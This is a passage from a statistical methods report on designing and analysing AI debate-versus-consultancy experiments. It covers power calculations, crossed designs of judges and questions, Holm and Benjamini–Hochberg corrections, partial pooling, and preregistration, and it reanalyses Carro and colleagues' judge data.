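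### Which gaps are plausible, and which are worth detecting

Faulty questions limit how accurate judges can be, and consultancy in the New York University study fell about 18.5 points short of that limit. To beat consultancy by 5 points, debate would have to remove 27% of these avoidable errors. A 10-point gap would require removing 54%, and a 15-point gap 81%. Planning a study around a 15-point gap would be optimistic.

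Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues all found accuracy gaps of about 10 points with human judges, and the final accuracies in the study by Carro and colleagues differ by 9. But when GPT-4 argued instead of people, Michael and colleagues found 78% accuracy under debate and 80% under consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate had a smaller advantage in earlier research on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges were language models, than in research on hidden passages. It also argues that consultancy is an artificially weak baseline when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The gap could well be smaller if the consultant can choose which answer to defend.

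Another reason to plan for less than 10 points is that published estimates tend to be too high, because significant results are more likely to be published and in small studies only large estimates are significant. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, reduce published effects by 15% in their examples. Even that reduction, from 10 points to 8.5, raises the requirement from 259 verdicts per protocol to 369.

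Researchers can instead plan around the smallest gap they would care about, which depends on how much time and money debate takes compared with the alternative. In the New York University study, human debates were 68% as long as human consultancies, so debate gave judges less to read as well as being more accurate. In that case, a 5-point gap, which would remove about a fifth of all errors, would be worth having. Someone who had to pay for a second advocate might want a larger gap.

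Gelman and Carlin point out that a gap worth detecting is not necessarily a likely one. A study with 259 verdicts per protocol is well designed to detect a 10-point advantage for debate. But if the true gap is 5 points, the study will give a significant result only about 27% of the time, and a non-significant result would be weak evidence about whether debate helps at all.

Detecting a gap also takes more verdicts when accuracy is near 50%, because verdicts vary most there. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, about 10 points more than after consultancy. Detecting a 10-point gap takes 356 verdicts per protocol if accuracy after consultancy is 60%, and 387 if it is 50%, which is roughly the accuracy Carro and colleagues observed.

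Removing faulty questions is an easy way to reduce the number of verdicts a study needs. Michael and colleagues asked debaters to rate whether the official answer was correct, and 13% of the ratings were at or below the midpoint of the scale. Suppose that 13% of questions are faulty and that judges are right half the time on them under either protocol. Overall accuracies of 74% and 84% would then correspond to 77.6% and 89.1% on the sound questions, a gap of 11.5 points. A study using only sound questions would need 164 verdicts per protocol instead of 259.

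### Simulating a crossed design

The formula assumes equal workloads and a simple test. Researchers who plan to fit a mixed-effects model to verdicts from a crossed design of judges and questions can estimate power more reliably by simulating the study. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, compared the two approaches on a large set of reaction times and found that the standard formula for crossed designs overestimated power.

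For a debate study, the simulation has these steps:

1. Fix the design: the number of judges and questions, and which judge sees which question under which protocol. No judge sees a question twice.
2. Choose the variances of the judge and question intercepts and of the protocol slopes, on the log-odds scale. For judges, the New York University model gives starting values of 0.2 for the intercept and 0.3 for the slope. No comparable estimates exist for questions, so it is sensible to try several values.
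3. Choose β₀ and β₁ so that average accuracy comes out at the intended levels, such as 74% and 84%. Converting these percentages directly to log-odds gives averages that are slightly too low, because the judges and questions vary.
4. Draw an intercept and a slope for every judge and every question from normal distributions with those variances.
5. Add up the terms for each planned verdict, convert the sum to a probability, and let a random number decide whether the verdict is right.
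6. Fit the planned model to these artificial verdicts and run the planned test. Record the p-value and whether the model converged.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at least 1,000 times, the minimum that Kumle and colleagues recommend. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

With 1,000 repetitions, a power estimate of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is precise enough. The main uncertainty comes from the variances and gap assumed in steps 2 and 3, so the whole procedure needs repeating with other plausible values. Running it with a true gap of zero is also useful, because the share of significant results is then the test's false positive rate. If that rate is 10% instead of 5%, the estimated power is also too high.

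A study can collect many responses and still have low power. Kumle and colleagues simulated a task in which 20 people, half of them native English speakers, each decided whether 100 strings of letters were words. Despite the 2,000 responses, the power to detect the assumed effect of native language was 16.7%, partly because errors were rare and partly because the comparison was between two groups of ten people. A debate study in which each judge works under only one protocol also compares separate groups of people, so it has the same weakness.

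### More judges, more questions or more verdicts per judge

For a balanced design, the variance formula for the gap gives a quick approximation of power before any simulation. The table uses the values from the earlier worked example, in which the true gap varies by 10 points between judges and 17 between questions. Every judge and every question appears equally often under both protocols. The power figures use a normal distribution, so they are slightly too high when there are few judges or questions.

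| Judges | Questions | Verdicts per judge | Total verdicts | Standard error | Power, 10-point gap | Power, 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 240 | 7.2 points | 29% | 11% |
| 40 | 12 | 12 | 480 | 6.2 points | 37% | 13% |
| 20 | 24 | 24 | 480 | 5.3 points | 47% | 16% |
| 20 | 48 | 12 | 240 | 5.7 points | 41% | 14% |
| 20 | 48 | 24 | 480 | 4.7 points | 57% | 19% |
| 40 | 48 | 12 | 480 | 4.4 points | 62% | 20% |
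| 40 | 96 | 24 | 960 | 3.3 points | 85% | 32% |

The fourth row has as many verdicts as the first and more power than the second, which has twice as many verdicts. The only change from the first row is that the judges no longer all answer the same 12 questions. When each response is a burden on participants, a practical design described by Judd and colleagues is to divide the participants into groups and give each group its own set of items. Twenty judges could form four groups of five, each with its own 12 questions.

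If each judge has answered only 12 of 48 questions, researchers can collect more verdicts from each judge or recruit more judges. Doubling each judge's workload raises power from 41% to 57%, while doubling the number of judges raises it to 62% with the same total number of verdicts. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* likewise concludes that adding people to a psychology experiment increases power more than adding trials. The difference here is small, though, and experienced judges may be more valuable than these figures indicate.

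As rules of thumb, Judd and colleagues suggest adding to whichever sample is smaller and to whichever has the larger variance. In this example, both rules favor adding questions. If debate helped equally on all questions, the power in the first row would be about 49% instead of 29%, and adding judges would raise it more than adding questions. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much the gap varies between questions, so a pilot study that measured this would be useful even if it were too small to compare the protocols.

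None of the designs comes close to 80% power for a 5-point gap. That gap is about 0.12 standard deviations of a single verdict, similar to the reaction-time effect that Brysbaert and Stevens analysed (0.09). They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people and 40 items. A psychologist can collect that many reaction times in a few days, but that many interactive debates would take years at the pace of the New York University study.

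### Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

Researchers who evaluate AI systems face a related choice between rating many items a few times each and rating fewer items many times. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this choice by simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical models to datasets of human ratings, such as how toxic a comment is, and used them to generate ratings from a human pool and two AI models. One AI model matched the human ratings perfectly, and the other was slightly distorted. They then checked how easily a test could tell the two AI models apart with different numbers of items and ratings per item.

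When the total number of ratings was fixed and a model's score was the average distance between its ratings and the human ones, it often helped to have fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. More items were better when the score counted only the items on which one model came closer than the other. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize related research similarly in *Building better AI benchmarks*, saying that more items help when the aim is to match the majority's answer and more raters help when the spread of opinion matters.

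The advice to use up to 100 raters per item does not carry over to debate. There is no single right answer to how toxic a comment is, so more ratings give a better picture of the range of opinion, which is part of what the researchers want to measure. A debate question has a known answer, and the outcome is average accuracy across questions. Homan and colleagues also use human ratings as the standard for comparing two models, whereas a debate study tests the people themselves.

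Third, Homan and colleagues treat ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) relaxed this assumption by resampling from real datasets while keeping track of who gave each rating. In a dataset of 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, the p-value for a difference in accuracy at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. In a dataset of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for significance rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. The problem is worse in debate studies with few judges.

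*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of ranking AI systems by human ratings, is a closer match for debate. It reports that rating *n* documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The variance formula leads to the same conclusion for debate, because with the numbers of verdicts and judges fixed, spreading the verdicts over more questions reduces the question term and leaves the others unchanged.

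This assumes that new questions cost nothing. In practice, someone has to find and check each question and produce its debates. Suppose this costs as much as *c* verdicts, and each question receives *m* verdicts in total. Let *R* be the numerator of the residual term. Apart from the judge term, the variance is then (τ²_Q + *R*/*m*)/*Q* and the cost is *Q*(*c* + *m*). The most economical number of verdicts per question is

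*m* = √(*cR*/τ²_Q).

In the worked example, *R* is 0.52 and τ²_Q is 0.03. The best number of verdicts per question is about 4 if preparing a question costs as much as one verdict, 9 if it costs as much as five, and 19 if it costs as much as twenty. Khan and colleagues' average of about 20 makes sense because they found few usable questions, and a shortage of questions favors collecting more verdicts on each one, much as a high cost per question does.

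### Getting more information from each verdict

The easiest improvement is usually to have every judge serve under both protocols. In the invented study with 240 verdicts, this lowered the standard error from 7.6 to 5.7 points. Leaving aside variation between questions, the power to detect a 10-point gap rises from 26% to 42% with the same number of verdicts. Randomizing the order of the protocols keeps judges' general improvement with practice from favoring either one, but it can't remove every influence of one protocol on the other. For example, judges who have seen a debater expose a lie may question their next consultant more sharply, which would shrink the measured gap.

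The same questions can also be used under both protocols, with different judges. This avoids carry-over because no judge sees the same question twice. If only judges or only questions can be paired across protocols, Judd and colleagues advise pairing whichever varies more.

Researchers can also ask judges for an answer before the arguments begin. Carro and colleagues did this to separate the effect of a debate from what judges already believed. The effect on power depends on *r*, the correlation between a judge's first and final answers. If σ² is the variance of a final answer, subtracting the first answer changes it to 2(1 − *r*)σ², which is lower only if *r* is above 0.5. Including the first answer as a predictor in a regression reduces the variance to about (1 − *r*²)σ², and in a reasonably large sample this does no harm even when *r* is small. With an *r* of 0.7, a study using the regression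 needs about half as many judges.

First answers are informative only when judges have some prior view of the question. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. If they had been forced to pick a side then, their choices would have been little better than chance, and subtracting them would have doubled the variance. The method also assumes that stating an answer does not make judges reluctant to abandon it. If it does, and debate and consultancy differ in how well they overcome this reluctance, the measured gap will differ from the gap among judges who never gave a first answer.

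Scoring sessions by the probabilities judges report can raise power much more. For example, judges might always be either 95% or 55% sure of their choice, and be right exactly that often. If they are 95% sure in half of the sessions under consultancy and in three quarters under debate, their accuracy is 75% and 85%. If we instead score each session by the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, the averages are 70.5% and 80.5%. The gap is still 10 points, but the two variances add up to 0.12 instead of 0.315, so the study needs only about 38% as many verdicts.

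Real judges are less well calibrated. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. On average, confidence differed from accuracy by 11 percentage points in human debates and by 17 in human consultancies, according to Michael and colleagues. A difference in average probability between protocols can therefore reflect judges' confidence as well as their accuracy.

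The choice of scoring rule matters too. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule rewards honest probabilities but punishes confident errors severely. Judges in human consultancies were right 74% of the time, yet their average score was −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% and stopping immediately. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the −1.24. Such a score would mislead someone who wants to know how often judges choose correctly, though someone who intends to act on the stated probabilities might prefer it to accuracy.

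### Sign errors and exaggeration

Low power makes a study likely to miss a real gap and makes a significant result harder to interpret. Gelman and Carlin propose two measures of the second problem. The sign error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. Both describe what would happen if researchers repeated the study many times.

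Let λ be the true gap divided by its standard error, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability of a significant estimate is Φ(λ − 1.96) in the right direction and Φ(−λ − 1.96) in the wrong direction. Power is the sum of these two probabilities, and the sign error rate is the wrong-direction probability divided by power. The exaggeration ratio is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true gap.

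The table applies this to a study with 154 debate verdicts and 96 consultancy verdicts, treated as independent, and assumes consultancy accuracy is 74%. If the true gap is 10 points, debate accuracy is 84% and the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/154 + 0.74 × 0.26/96), or 5.4 points, so λ is 1.86.

| True gap | Power | Sign error rate | Exaggeration ratio | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
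| 2 points | 6% | 16% | 6.7 | 13 points |
| 5 points | 15% | 1.4% | 2.7 | 14 points |
| 10 points | 46% | 0.01% | 1.5 | 15 points |
| 15 points | 83% | almost 0 | 1.1 | 17 points |

As the last column shows, a significant result from a study of this size will typically show a gap of 13 to 17 points, whether debate is truly 2 points better or 15. Clustering with a design effect of 1.5 lowers the power for a true 10-point gap to 33% and raises the exaggeration ratio to 1.7.

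The exaggeration ratio is an average and can't be used to correct a particular estimate. The New York University gap of 10.5 points was barely significant, which makes it smaller than most significant estimates, so dividing it by 1.5 would be a mistake. If the true gap is 10 points, the estimate is almost right, and if the true gap is 5 points, the estimate is about double the true gap.

Gelman and Carlin's examples are more extreme. In one, a survey of nearly 3,000 people found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. Research on human births suggests the true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Debate researchers have no comparable body of earlier evidence,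 so assuming a range of true gaps, as in the table, is more honest than assuming a single value.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) argues that these measures help neither with designing a study nor with interpreting its results, although they may be valuable in teaching. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as saying that he sees the value of the calculations as mainly rhetorical.

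The criticism of the sign error rate seems right for debate studies, since wrong signs are rare unless the true gap is tiny. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends reporting the critical effect size instead, which is the smallest estimate that would have been significant. It was about 10 points in the New York University study. Reporting it gives most of the same warning without requiring a guess about the true gap. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant estimate in favor of debate must be at least twice the true gap.

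The critique also recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. This suits debate, where a gap of 1 point would interest few people, but it requires more verdicts. Showing that a true 10-point gap exceeds 3 points means detecting a 7-point difference, which takes about twice as many verdicts as showing that the gap differs from zero at the same significance threshold ((10/7)² = 2.04).

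### Power calculated from the observed gap

Researchers sometimes calculate a study's power after the fact by treating the observed gap as the true one. This adds no information to the two-sided p-value, because both depend only on *z*, the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. The calculated power is approximately Φ(*z* − 1.96), so a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to a power of about 50%, 0.3 to about 18% and 0.005 to about 80%.

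Power calculated from the observed effect is low for every non-significant result, so a low value doesn't explain away the result. Nor does a high value confirm a significant result. For the New York University study, the p-value of 0.043 corresponds to a power of about 53%, which adds no information to the p-value.

The 46% in the table is close to that figure because the assumed gap of 10 points happens to be close to the observed 10.5. The two calculations differ in where the gap comes from. Ten points is a reasonable assumption because Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues found similar gaps with other judges. Those estimates may themselves be too high, so the row for 5 points deserves as much attention.

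## Comparing many protocols and subgroups

The power calculations so far concern a single comparison between two protocols. Many debate studies test several protocols and then divide the judges by skill, confidence or prior belief, and each extra test raises the chance of at least one false positive. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, with 507 human judges, five protocols and ten general topics, is a good case for examining this problem because readers can recover most of the underlying counts from its tables.

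### How false positives accumulate

If two protocols are equally good, a test at the 0.05 threshold correctly finds nothing 95% of the time. With *k* independent tests and no true effects, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

The familywise error rate is the probability of getting at least one false positive across a set of tests. The simplest way to limit it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the familywise rate at or below 5% even when the tests are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Tests in debate studies are often related. If four protocols are compared with the same consultancy group and that group happens to do badly, all four will look good.

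The correction reduces power. The table shows how power falls as the number of tests grows, starting from 80% for a single test.

| Tests | Chance of a false positive, uncorrected | Bonferroni threshold | Power for each true effect | Extra verdicts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 80% | none |
| 3 | 14% | 0.0167 | 66% | 33% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 59% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 50% | 70% |
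| 20 | 64% | 0.0025 | 41% | 90% |

Researchers can easily underestimate how many tests an analysis includes. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of an experiment with three factors that have two, three and three levels. A standard analysis of variance tests each factor and every combination of factors, which makes seven tests, and the chance of at least one false positive is 30%.

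Dividing the data also reduces power, even before any correction for multiple comparisons, because each part contains fewer verdicts. In the detective-story study, the combined effect of rhetorical manipulation was significant, but none of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own.

### Three corrections applied to five p-values

Suppose researchers compare five new protocols with consultancy and obtain the p-values in the first column below. The other columns give adjusted p-values, which we can compare directly with 0.05.

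| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by five, which leaves one protocol significant. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next smallest by four and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. This leaves two protocols significant and still limits the familywise error rate. If three of the five protocols have no true effect, for example, Holm's method can produce a false positive only when one of those three has a p-value below 0.05/3, which happens with probability at most 5%. Holm's method never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity.

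The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 5/1, the second by 5/2, the third by 5/3 and so on. If a smaller p-value then has a higher adjusted value than a larger one, it is given the larger one's adjusted value. Four protocols are significant under this procedure. Benjamini–Hochberg suits researchers who are screening many protocols and will test the promising ones again, since they can tolerate a few false positives. Holm is a better choice when a single false positive would lead people to adopt a protocol that does not work.

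### Which tests belong in one family

All three methods require researchers to decide which tests to count together, and this decision can matter more than the choice of method. If researchers correct only within small groups of tests, false positives accumulate across the groups. If they correct for every test in an article, an exploratory analysis in the appendix makes the main result harder to establish.

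A reasonable rule is to put tests in the same family if a significant result on any of them would support the same claim. The claim that at least one of five protocols beats consultancy needs a correction for five tests. A single main comparison that the researchers named in advance needs no correction, and their side analyses can form a separate family.

Carro and colleagues used Holm's method throughout. In their experiments with language models as judges, they treated the tests for each research question as a separate family and published the p-values before and after correction. They ran 14 tests of whether panels of seven judges do better than panels of three. When judges' votes were weighted in proportion to their confidence, final accuracy was 62% with seven judges and 55% with three. The p-value was 0.018 before correction and 0.24 after. Researchers who had tested only confidence-weighted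 panels could have reported a significant benefit from the same data.

### A rise after debate and no rise after consultancy

In the main human result, accuracy among the 92 judges who read a debate rose from 41.3% (38 right answers) before the debate to 57.6% (53) after it, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.028. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

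Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the judges who changed their answer. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would be about 0.0026 (calculated exactly from the recovered counts). The result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 19 tests.

The adjusted value is about 11 times the recovered one. The factor is about 22 for a subgroup of 45 judges who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Thirteen moved to the right answer and two moved away from it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.007, but the published adjusted value is 0.163. Within one family, Holm's method would not have multiplied the larger p-value by the larger factor, so the overall and subgroup changes were probably in separate families.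 Separating them seems sensible, because the overall result should not become weaker whenever someone divides the judges in a new way.

McNemar's test treats the 92 judges as independent, although about nine of them judged each general topic. Among single language-model judges, the intraclass correlation of final accuracy within topics was at most 0.04. If the changes in human answers were equally correlated, the design effect would be about 1.3 and the p-value would remain below 0.01. The data are public, so anyone could check this with a test that reverses the signs of the topics' net changes in every combination. With ten topics, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. Testing each topic separately would be pointless because only 23 judges changed their answer, and a topic would need at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach significance.

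A rise in accuracy after debate could also have other causes. Judges began below 50%, so more of them could improve than get worse. A quarter of the judges switched answers, and if that quarter had been chosen at random, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points ((54 − 38) × 0.25 / 92). A comparison group is therefore necessary, and here it is 80 people who questioned a consultant. Sixteen of them moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The p-value is 0.86 before correction and 1.0 after.

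Carro and colleagues summarize the two results by saying that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. This correctly describes which tests were significant, but it does not show that debate is better than consultancy, because neither test compares them. Gelman and Stern made this point in the title of their 2006 article, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

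Two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would describe as strong evidence and no evidence. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a difference of 1.53. But the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √2 times as large as that of each estimate, so the results are only 1.08 standard errors apart, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.28.

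Many researchers conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles found this mistake in about half of the articles where it was possible. It is also easy to make in debate research. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate's lead was significant among judges with mainstream beliefs (15 points, p < 0.01) but not among skeptical judges (5 points, p = 0.2). This does not by itself show that debate helps the first group more. Separate tests can also miss a real difference. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example in which two groups do not differ significantly on either of two occasions, although the pattern suggests that the gap between them changed.

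### Comparing debate with consultancy directly

The recovered counts allow three direct comparisons. The values in the table are calculated from those counts on the assumption that judges are independent, with no correction for multiple tests.

| Comparison | Debate's lead | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |
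| Change from first answer | 18.8 points | 8.8 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answer | 12.4 points | 7.2 points | −2 to 27 | 0.09 |

Comparing final accuracy assumes that none of the consultancy group's 10-point head start would have persisted if the protocols were equally good, while comparing changes assumes that all of it would have. Across the two protocols, judges who were right at first were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right at the end than judges who were wrong at first. We would therefore expect about 3.6 of the 10 points to persist, and adding them to the 8.9-point difference in final accuracy gives approximately the third estimate. A regression that includes the first answer as a predictor makes this adjustment.

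The adjusted comparison is the best justified of the three. If judges had been randomly assigned to protocols, all three would be right on average, and the adjusted one would usually be the most precise. But Carro and colleagues mention random assignment only to questions within a topic, not to protocols. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of the roughly 690 people they recruited. The two groups could therefore differ in ways that the first answer does not capture. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that a spurious difference in change can arise when the control group starts at a different level, so the one significant result in the table should be treated with caution. That result would also lose significance after a Bonferroni correction for just two tests.

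Debate's advantage over consultancy came entirely from misleading fewer of the judges who were already right. Of the judges who were right at first, 11% abandoned the right answer after debate (4 of 38) and 44% after consultancy (18 of 41), a difference with a p-value of about 0.001 by Fisher's exact test. Of those who were wrong at first, 35% corrected themselves after debate (19 of 54) and 41% after consultancy (16 of 39). This subgroup comparison was chosen after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation, but it fits the idea that an opponent can expose a consultant's false claims.

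### Partial pooling as an alternative

Two other groups in the study also read debates and answered again before discussing the question. One group then joined other people in a chat room, and the other joined two language models. Until then, all three groups had done the same task, so their results give three estimates of the same kind of change.

| Group | Judges | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain | Standard error | Gain after partial pooling |
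|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 19 | 4 | 16.3 points | 4.9 points | 12 points |
| Later discussion with people | 127 | 21 | 7 | 11.0 points | 4.1 points | 11 points |
| Later discussion with models | 105 | 18 | 14 | 3.8 points | 5.4 points | 9 points |

The study's headline result is the largest of the three gains. The gains differ only slightly more than they would by chance if the true gain were the same in every group (p = 0.23). A simple random-effects calculation from the table gives a standard deviation of about 3 points for the true gains. Partial pooling uses this estimate to move each gain towards the average of about 11 points, moving the least precise gains furthest.

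Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling instead of the usual corrections. A Bonferroni correction would leave the estimate of 16.3 unchanged and widen its confidence interval. Partial pooling reduces the estimate itself, which is useful because the largest of several noisy results is probably too large. It also gives more precise estimates when the true effects are similar.

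The approach depends on a model of how the true effects vary. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) shows that confident claims about an effect's direction become very rare when true effects are small compared with the noise, but this result assumes that the prior and the model of the data are correct. With only three groups, the true variation is hard to estimate and could easily be 0 or 10 points instead of 3. Pooling also makes more sense for three groups with the same task than for protocols that researchers designed to differ. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) reports that Gelman later called it a horrible irony that he had written the article and now spent so much time worrying about multiple comparisons.

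Combining the three debate groups also largely removes the problem of unequal starting points. Their 324 judges went from 48.5% to 58.6% accuracy, and the consultancy group started at 51.3%. Debate's lead is then 9.9 points on final accuracy (p = 0.11) and 12.7 points on change (p = 0.10). These leads are much closer together than 8.9 and 18.8 were, and they are close to the gaps of about 10 points in other human studies. They suggest that debate probably helped more than consultancy, but with only 80 consultancy judges the evidence is weak.

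### What a medium effect means in percentage points

Carro and colleagues based their power analysis on the interaction between protocol and prior belief, which they describe as the most demanding effect, rather than on this comparison. They calculated that detecting a medium-sized interaction (*f* = 0.25) required at least 200 participants, or 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief.

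An interaction of this size typically moves group averages by about 12.5 points when accuracy is near 50%. If a protocol raises accuracy by 12.5 points for judges with a true general belief and lowers it by 12.5 points for the others, the accuracy gap between the two groups grows by 25 points. The calculation therefore assumes that this gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across protocols. If four of the five protocols had the same gap, the fifth would have to differ from them by 62.5 points to produce that standard deviation.

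Under all five protocols, judges who began with the true general belief had higher final accuracy than the other judges, by 23 to 29 points. The study had ample power to detect a very large interaction between protocol and starting belief, and it found no sign of one.

The study had much less power for the simpler question of whether final accuracy differed between two protocols. With the planned minimum of 40 judges per protocol, this comparison has 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 31 percentage points. With the actual groups of 92 and 80 judges, the required gap falls to about 21 points, and the power to detect a 10-point gap was about 26%. The conventional effect-size label "medium" was therefore a poor guide, and a calculation in percentage points would have made the low power obvious.

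### Voting with regrouped judges

The highest human accuracies in the study come from voting. Carro and colleagues took 216 existing judges from the three debate groups and formed 72 artificial groups of three, each made up of judges who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted in proportion to confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases have an adjusted p-value of 0.028.

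Many of the same answers contribute to more than one of these tests, so the results do not independently confirm that debate works. Holm's method remains valid when tests overlap, but three significant results from overlapping data are weaker evidence than three from separate samples.

Voting also enlarges the measured gain mechanically. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

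3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Near 50%, each additional point of individual accuracy adds about 1.5 points to the majority's accuracy. The 216 judges' individual accuracy rose 13 points, since 43 moved to the right answer and 15 moved away from it. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 19 points, which matches the published gain. The formula assumes equally accurate judges, so the close match is partly luck, but majority voting can still turn a 13-point gain into one of about 19 points without the debates being any more informative.

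Part of the larger gain comes from a lower starting point, because a majority vote is less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong. Final accuracy is a fairer measure of whether voting helps. Majority voting reached 62.5%, about 4 points above the 58.6% for all 324 individual judges, and weighting votes by confidence got two more of the 72 groups right. This improvement is plausible and could be worth having, but the study is too small to measure it well. The result also depends on which judges were grouped together, and repeating the random grouping many times would show how much.

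Carro and colleagues were more careful with the people who actually discussed the debates, applying a sign-flipping test to each chat room's net change in correct answers. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after.

### Whether the benefit transfers to related questions

In another condition, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related questions, because final accuracy was close to the 57.6% in the ordinary debate condition.

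The difference of 0.8 points is not significant, but this is not evidence of equality. The published 95% interval extends from 15.0 points in favor of the new question to 13.3 points in favor of the debated one. If the true difference were 13.3 points in favor of the debated question, accuracy on the new question would be around 45% and almost the whole benefit could have disappeared. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin, would not establish equivalence for any margin below about 12 points.

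A more direct test of transfer is whether judges did better than chance on the new question. They gave 52 right answers out of 89, which has an unadjusted p-value of about 0.14. This is weak evidence of transfer that the adjusted p-value of 1.0 obscures, but it doesn't establish that transfer occurred.

Carro and colleagues also calculated an interval for accuracy in this condition by resampling whole topics. It runs from 49% to 67%, about as wide as the 48% to 69% we would get by treating judges as independent. Differences between topics therefore seem to matter little here, although a bootstrap with only ten clusters tends to give intervals that are slightly too narrow. The main limitation is the number of judges, since distinguishing a true accuracy of 58% from chance with 80% power would take about 300 judges, more than three times as many as took part.

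## Preregistration and freedom in the analysis

Holm's method and similar corrections depend on the number of tests. That number is hard to establish if researchers report a single test but would have chosen a different one had the verdicts come out differently. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they see the data. It works only if the record is specific enough to rule out alternative analyses and somebody compares it with the published article.

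### Choices that remain after the verdicts are in

A debate researcher who has not committed to a plan can still decide several things late in the study:

- When to stop. If researchers test 240 independent verdicts after every 48 and stop at the first significant result, the false positive rate is about 14% instead of 5%.
- Which judges and questions to exclude. There are respectable reasons both to keep and to drop a judge who answered quickly or a question with a doubtful answer key.
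- How to score ties and confidence. Suppose 10% of debates and 4% of consultancies end with the judge at exactly 50%. Counting these ties as half right instead of wrong raises debate's lead by 3 points.
- Which baseline to use. In the data of Carro and colleagues, debate's lead over consultancy was significant only when measured by change from the first answer.
- Which random effects to keep. Leaving out the protocol slopes can greatly increase false positives.
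- Which pilots to count. Early sessions can become practice if they went badly and data if they went well.

Six analysis choices with only two options each give 2⁶ = 64 possible analyses. These analyses overlap heavily, so they inflate false positives much less than 64 independent tests would.

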